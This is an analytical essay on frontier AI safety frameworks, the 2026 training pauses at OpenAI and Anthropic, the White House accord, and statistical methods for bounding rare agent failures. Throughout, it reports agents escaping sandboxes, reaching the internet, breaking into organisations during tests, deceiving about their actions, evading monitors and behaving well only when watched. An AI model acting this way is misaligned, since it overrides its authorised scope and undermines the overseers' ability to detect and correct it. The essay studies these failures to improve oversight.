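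A "human in the loop" may approve an action beforehand or respond to an alarm afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring of its own research relies on the second arrangement, with people it calls "human responders". The main thing to measure is the delay. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged a breach in September within 15 minutes, and that a person began to review it three minutes later. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November to cut off a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. At those speeds, an agent would be able to keep acting for up to about 19 minutes, plus the time the reviewer takes to decide. OpenAI still chooses which alerts reach a person, and that person can make the wrong decision, as its responders did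 in June over the ExploitGym alert.

"Trusted access" means giving vetted customers abilities that the public doesn't get. OpenAI used the phrase in February 2026 for its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, and in November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted security customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The promise fails if a vetted customer misuses the model or someone steals a customer's account, so the company would need to report how often each happens. The company also decides who counts as trusted and how fast the group grows. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber within weeks to all approved customers in the same access tier.

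"Appropriate safeguards" is the hardest of the five to check, because the word "appropriate" sets no standard. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* offers to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". A company could instead promise, with 95% confidence, no more than one severe unauthorised action per 100,000 sessions. To support that claim, it would need about 300,000 independent sessions with no such action.

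### Three frameworks for severe harm

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly address catastrophes. OpenAI defines severe harm as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A company could therefore follow its framework and still sell an agent that routinely uses other people's passwords to open customer databases.

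OpenAI's duties depend mainly on what a model can do. The company tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" capability in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, made GPT-6 Astra the first model to be rated Critical, in cybersecurity. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership can reject them, and the board can reverse leadership's decision.

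The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes another exception. If a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that OpenAI itself judges that overall risk would not increase.

Google DeepMind's commitments also depend on a model's capabilities. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. Since the framework's September 2025 version, the company has also reviewed large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the levels for automating AI research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the latest version as an improvement, partly because it adds security measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers, but finds the new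 governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

Anthropic relies more on regular reporting. Its policy provides for periodic Risk Reports, which assess the dangers its models pose and the measures against them. It also provides for outside review of some of those reports.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | High or Critical capability in a tracked area | Mainly the schedule for Risk Reports | A capability level linked to severe harm |
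| Internal deployment | Covered, including safeguards during development at Critical | Covered through Risk Reports | Covered when large in scale, for AI research capabilities |
| Effect of evidence from use | Can prompt a new assessment; the board can reverse decisions | Can change the next Risk Report | Can lead to revised safeguards and a revised safety case |

All three companies can therefore reverse a release decision based on evidence from use, but none of their frameworks appears to set a rate of misbehaviour at which the company must withdraw a model. In most cases, the people who approved a release also decide whether later evidence is bad enough to reverse it.

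California's SB 53 gives such documents some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, though they may change it if they publish the new version and their reasons. OpenAI covers legal requirements in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says its Preparedness Framework may go further and may define catastrophic risk differently. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce.

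### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

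Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability levels had proved more ambiguous than expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone.

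The argument about competitors is plausible, but the pledge existed precisely for times of competitive pressure. A company under no such pressure has little reason to deploy an unsafe model, so it has little need to promise not to. If every developer will hold back only if the others do, each can cite the others as its reason to continue. The levels are ambiguous, but that is a better reason to revise them than to drop the duty to stop.

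The rewritten policy added disclosure duties, so outsiders can check whether a Risk Report appeared on time and whether its reasoning holds up. But the old policy specified what would happen if the protections were inadequate, while the new one mostly requires Anthropic to explain its decision.

Anthropic has revised its safety policy more often in 2026 than in earlier years. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five from February to July 2026. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a promise therefore has to know which version was in force at the time, though frequent revision doesn't necessarily mean the policy has weakened.

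### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work in 2026 after their agents had reached systems they were not supposed to reach.

| Decision | Evidence behind it | Stated condition for resuming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: pauses training of models meant for release | Hugging Face breach; early signs that Astra might be Critical | Hardened environments and more monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
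| OpenAI, August: holds its largest planned training run | The same | "More evidence of alignment" | Started on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September: pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | Research model reached the internet | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September: shelves release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No published pass mark | October release cancelled |
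| Anthropic, August: halts external cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training environments | Followed three break-ins during tests | No published pass mark | Training environments paused for several weeks |

In the August pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI had also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code. It said the security work involved great cost and delay.

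OpenAI stated the condition for the largest run in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, but did not specify how much evidence of alignment would be enough. The run started ten days after OpenAI announced the hold, so outsiders could see that the company had waited but not whether it had met a standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

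On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The August work had left at least one gap, although discovery now took minutes, compared with nine days in July. During the pause that followed, OpenAI moved frontier training and evaluation into environments without internet access, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and ran the tests in which agents tried to break out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version.

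OpenAI had better evidence for resuming in October than in August, because by then it had attacked its own defences, found specific weaknesses and repaired them. But OpenAI chose the tests and judged the repairs itself, and it announced the resumption more than three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that summer, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, and they had not verified the repairs.

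OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards despite its Critical rating. The test results are evidence of propensity, or how the model tends to behave, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly ties duties to capability. The decision suggests that evidence about behaviour can stop a release even where the framework sets no threshold for it. Without a threshold, if OpenAI releases a later version, outsiders cannot tell whether it has fixed the problem or become more tolerant of it.

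OpenAI presented the pauses and the shelving as company decisions. Its framework lets leadership make the final decision, but the published evidence doesn't show whether the Safety Advisory Group proposed each step or whether leadership overruled anyone.

Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, disclosed that the company had paused higher-risk training environments and stopped having outside parties run cyber evaluations. Its models had broken into three organisations during tests of that kind. Anthropic had removed the pledge to pause from its policy in February, so the halt shows that a company can stop without such a pledge, but not what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing a major release.

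### The White House accord

A day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

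The document is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its commitments. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
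2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

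Parts of the accord are still easier to check than many framework promises, such as whether a company has a board committee and an outside auditor. It is harder to determine what the auditor has to examine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor and no single testing method. One company could open its monitoring records while another commissions a narrow review, and both could claim to comply.

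OpenAI has already cited the accord in this way. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that its November agreements with outside evaluators "support" its commitments under the accord. But the accord calls for an assessment of whether controls and monitoring work as intended, and the scope of METR's broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors had not yet been agreed. The agreements therefore satisfy the third layer only partially, at best.

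### November and December

OpenAI has come under more pressure since the accord to show that it keeps its promises. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. If the case goes to trial, a court may examine internal records that no framework obliges OpenAI to publish.

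OpenAI has also tightened some rules. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Whether the approved cases meet that aspiration depends on who approves them and how strictly.

Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

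perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower one.

A numerical threshold would leave less room for argument than "appropriate", but the proposed one has serious weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable as an agent without crossing the threshold. The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot verify, and the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

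OpenAI cited its own pause as an example of a costly decision it had made without knowing whether competitors followed comparable standards. Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It also said that safety incidents had played no part in the decision, so the delay isn't evidence that Anthropic stops when its safeguards fail.

### Why the wording is flexible

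Companies have a good reason to avoid fixed rules. When OpenAI wrote its framework in April 2025, it could hardly have specified protections against 1,200 agents sharing an improvised message board. A rule requiring a particular sandbox might have led the company to keep using it after agents had learned to escape. Flexible wording let OpenAI add offline environments and faster monitoring as soon as evidence showed they were needed, and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra for a failing that its capability thresholds did not measure.

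The same wording allows a company to decide after the fact that it has complied. If a model gets past a safeguard, the company can call the safeguard appropriate for what it knew at the time. If the company can't meet a requirement, it can rewrite the requirement, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, or cite a competitor's release, as OpenAI's framework permits. A company could do either of these in good faith or for convenience, and the public record would look much the same.

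To help readers assess a change to its framework, a company could publish what the previous version would have required for the models it is about to train or release. If both versions lead to the same decision, the change may only be a clarification. If the old version would have stopped a release that the new one permits, readers can take that into account when they judge the company's reasons.

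Flexibility about safeguards is also easier to defend than flexibility about results. The invoice agent's developer could reserve the right to replace the sandbox, monitor or approval step at any time, while committing to a maximum rate of unauthorised database access and to withdrawing the agent if the measured rate exceeds it. The developer could then change the safeguards in response to new evidence without changing what counts as failure.

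## Can evidence from use show that a system is safe enough?

A developer that promises a maximum rate of unauthorised database access needs a safety case, which is an argument that its agent will stay below that rate. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

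Evidence from use can support a safety case well if the harm is limited and happens often enough to measure, and if the system changes little. Such evidence alone cannot show that a catastrophe is rare enough, because nobody can observe enough runs beforehand.

### A safety case for the invoice agent

A safety case starts from a top claim and divides it into sub-claims, each with its own evidence. A careful one also lists *defeaters*, findings that would make a claim untenable.

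Suppose the company wants to show that the current version of its coding agent exposes customers' data in no more than 1 in 100,000 sessions when repairing the invoice software. The claim has to name the version and the job because an argument about one agent in one setting may not hold for a different agent or setting.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent finds a stray password or a hidden instruction, it almost always ignores it | Static evaluation on a fixed set of such situations | Signs that the model recognised the tests |
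| It rarely tries to open customers' data in ordinary jobs | Deployment simulation on the company's past coding sessions | More attempts after release than the simulation forecast |
| If it tries, it cannot reach the database | Permissions and a network block that engineers have tried to get round | A route that nobody tried |
| If it gets through, someone stops it before data leave the company | Monitoring records, including planted cases and measured delays | Missed cases or late responses |
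| Current work and software match what the company tested | Records of versions, tools and kinds of job | A new model, tool or kind of job |

Some of these sub-claims matter more than others. The network block and the monitor back each other up, so the case may still hold if one of them fails. Nothing backs up the claim that current conditions match the tested ones, and if they don't match, the simulation provides little evidence about next month's sessions.

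Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. Suppose the top claim needs all five sub-claims to be true, and the company is 95% sure of each. It can then be only about 77% sure that all five are true if the doubts are independent, and can guarantee only 75% if they are not independent.

The company should keep revising its safety argument as operating data comes in. After release, the monitor's count of attempts becomes better evidence than the simulation's forecast, and if the count is high, the company should re-examine whether the system is safe enough. Safety engineers call an argument revised in this way a *dynamic safety case*. For it to work, the company has to decide in advance what rate of attempts would lead it to restrict the agent.

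A full safety case would be much longer than this table. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for frontier models, and says a complete one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, but that a safety case would ideally end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

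On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI's guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard:

- **Alignment training.** Developers check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, using both agents and people. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they should also track whether models recognise tests, with set thresholds for blocking a run, and should keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning.
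- **Containment.** Developers harden the sandbox and the infrastructure around it, and let models from frontier training runs attack both. They keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
- **Monitoring.** A live monitor should catch most known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

The guidelines also set out how people should challenge a case. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that someone who did not write the case writes a "dissent report" looking for weaknesses in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start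 a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

This would make training decisions easier to challenge, at least inside the company. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so a training run could satisfy all of them without supporting the claim about the invoice agent.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the list a good aspiration and says the industry would be "miles ahead" if OpenAI carried it out in full, but he doubts that this would be enough for a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. That would be a good amendment because blocked attempts reveal a lot.

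Much of this is still a plan. OpenAI has published the guidelines, and said in September that it was putting them into practice and writing a framework to codify them. By 18 November, it said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to customers. It does not seem to have published a completed case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI describes its embedded assessors' work as complementing its safety cases, but Apollo's two reports are still to come. A common standard is further away, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

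### How much a clean record proves

The 3/n limit on the failure rate after n clean, independent sessions is the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a million conversations include no harmful ones, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3 per million. In a product with a billion conversations a month, that rate would mean up to 3,000 harmful conversations a month.

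Such a record will usually contain no case of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If users then held 10 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about once a day.

One harmful session raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. To support its limit of 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 sessions if none exposed data, about 470,000 if one did, or about 630,000 if two did. It has to choose the number of sessions beforehand. If it keeps collecting sessions until the result looks acceptable, its chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe agent will exceed 5%.

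The bound also doubles if the monitor misses half of the harms.

The bound can rise much further when sessions are not independent. A team may give its agent similar jobs for months, and its hundredth safe session adds little to the first. Statisticians approximate this by replacing n with an effective number,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of sessions per team and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With 100 sessions per team and a ρ of 0.1, a million sessions count for only about 92,000. The upper bound rises from 3 per million to roughly 33.

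### Making rare failures common enough to count

Researchers can use *importance sampling* to estimate the rates of some rare failures without waiting for millions of sessions. They sample more heavily from cases in which failure is more likely, then correct the estimate for this oversampling.

If p(x) is the probability that the real model produces output x and q(x) the probability that an altered model does, the estimated failure rate from k outputs of the altered model is

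(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real agent opens the database in 1 of 10,000 runs, and an altered version does so in half of its runs, with every such run 5,000 times as likely as before. In 500 runs of the altered version, about 250 open the database. Each counts for 1/5,000 of a failure, which gives 250/5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to see even a few cases.

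Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used steering to make small open-weight models less safe, then corrected the results for this change. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

They also showed why testing one answer per prompt reveals little. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each request once, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The figures for 10,000 answers depend heavily on the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests,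 even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

Importance sampling has a bigger weakness when the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the real agent takes passwords from messages in 1 of 10,000 runs and from configuration files in another 1 of 10,000. The altered agent takes them from messages in half of its runs, but from configuration files in only one in a million. A sample of 500 runs will almost certainly include no configuration-file case, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. If one does appear, its weight of 100 will make the estimate far too high.

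*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its sampling on inputs where models tend to fail, but also draws some samples from the original mix to limit the weights. If a tenth of the samples come from the original mix, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents extreme estimates, but 500 runs would still have only about a 0.5% chance of including the configuration-file case.

Another way is to leave the model unaltered. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many answers with the original model and regularly shifts computing effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. This avoids the search for a suitable altered model, but the gain depends on how well the internal activity predicts the failures that matter.

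Long agent runs make reweighting harder. If an altered agent is 10% more likely than the real one to take each of 200 steps in a run, the run gets a weight of about five billionths. Small differences at each step can therefore determine the estimate. The calculation also needs the model's probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate each test prompt's chance of drawing a bad answer, p, and convert it into a score,

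ψ = −log(−log p).

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. One forecasting method fits that line to the ten highest scores and extends it to forecast the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. In tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all tests, forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

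With that accuracy, a developer could tell that a failure is likely to appear after release, but could not show that its rate is within the company's limit of 1 in 100,000 unless the forecast were far below that limit. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Fitting a line to ten prompts makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test.

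Red teams produce a different kind of evidence. They can find a failure, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one is different from estimating its probability.

### Evidence that arrives after the harm

David Robinson worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years before he left. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his criticism that the company fixes problems only when they emerge and that this effectively guarantees failures. He cites the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

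Developers can reply that they learn from small failures before large ones, as OpenAI tried to do in August by holding back its largest training run. Simulations and blocked attempts can also give warning before anyone gets hurt.

The reply works for harms that a company can tolerate a few times. To show from a clean record that the rate of a harm is below 3/n, the company has to run n real sessions. If the true rate is exactly 3/n, it should expect three harms in those sessions, however large n is. A company may accept three deleted test files to learn this, but it can't accept three leaks of every customer's data. The case that such a leak won't happen therefore has to rest on what the agent is unable to do and on controls that engineers can test beforehand.

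### A new model or tool

Evidence from past use applies to the version of the system that was used. If the invoice agent has completed 300,000 clean sessions with its old model and 3,000 with a new one, pooling them gives an upper bound of about 1 exposure per 100,000 sessions. The new model's sessions alone give an upper bound of 100 per 100,000. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from assuming that the two models behave alike.

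Replaying old sessions through the new model tests that assumption, although OpenAI's forecasts have sometimes been wrong by a factor of ten or more. Evidence about a network block carries over better than some other evidence because the block does not depend on the model behaving well. Earlier trials of the block remain useful, provided that the new model is no better at finding ways around it. OpenAI's long-running model was better at finding ways around restrictions, and escaped a sandbox that had contained earlier models.

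A new tool is harder to deal with because the old sessions contain no examples of its use. If the company connects the agent to its payment system, it should treat the payment work as having no safety record and start again with close supervision of that work. It can still use what it knows about repairing tests.

### Training against the measurement

When developers train a model to stop doing what their monitor flags, the number of flags may fall because the model has learned to behave better or because it has learned to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

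OpenAI's head of safety systems said the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive about its actions than GPT-6 Astra, according to the *Wall Street Journal* interview that thezvi quotes. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model with more reinforcement learning. If a successor does well on the same deception tests, outsiders will need to know whether training used those tests or similar ones.

Developers should fix known faults, but they can keep some evidence out of training, as researchers do when they hold back test data. For the invoice agent, one monitor could supply training examples while a separate team measured the result with a second monitor and different planted cases. Each time the developer sees a poor result and trains again, the measurement becomes less independent of training, so the second monitor needs fresh cases too. OpenAI's rule that graders should not see a model's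 reasoning has a similar purpose, because it removes one way that training can reward reasoning that hides the model's intentions.

### Good behaviour under observation

A capable model might behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. It is less likely to suspect a test in real use, but it may still know that monitors read its traces.

If a model always behaves when watched, a company can get the behaviour it wants by monitoring every session. This is a reasonable argument for relying on monitors when the model has limited ability. It fails if the model can find an unmonitored route or do lasting damage before anyone responds.

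A large number of clean sessions is weaker evidence than it seems if a model waits for a good opportunity, because sessions without one don't show what it would do when one came. If the model would have seen a safe chance to steal data in only 100 of a million clean sessions, then n is 100, and the upper bound on the theft rate is 3% per opportunity. Nobody can count those opportunities directly, because they depend on what the model believes.

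Developers can test whether an agent will misuse passwords by leaving some where they appear to be unwatched, although the agent may recognise the trap. They can also examine its reasoning and internal activity for signs of a plan. There is little evidence so far of models hiding long-term aims in real use. But a patient, deceptive model would also have a clean record, so a clean record can't be the main evidence that a model isn't deceptive.

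### Aviation as a model

OpenAI and Robinson both cite aviation as an example of more rigorous safety work. Its practice of investigating accidents transfers well to AI. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation says in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that investigators try to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, rather than assign blame. OpenAI's guidelines take a similar approach, with unalterable transcripts that serve as a flight recorder and public reports after serious incidents.

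The statistics transfer less well. Regulators commonly expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through flight alone would, by the 3/n rule, take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Manufacturers therefore test components separately, analyse how they could fail together and rely on backups whose failures are largely independent.

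A safety case is harder to make for an AI agent than for an aircraft. Engineers can't break a model's judgement into parts with known failure rates, and OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon match aviation's, because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. The safeguards around a model are also not very independent. For example, Claude Code's automatic reviewer and human testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands. Unlike a hydraulic pump, an agent may also try to get around its safeguards, for example by spending an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox after being blocked.

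Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, so what investigators learn from one accident can protect the same type of aircraft for years. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a developer may replace a model before it has enough sessions to support a useful bound.
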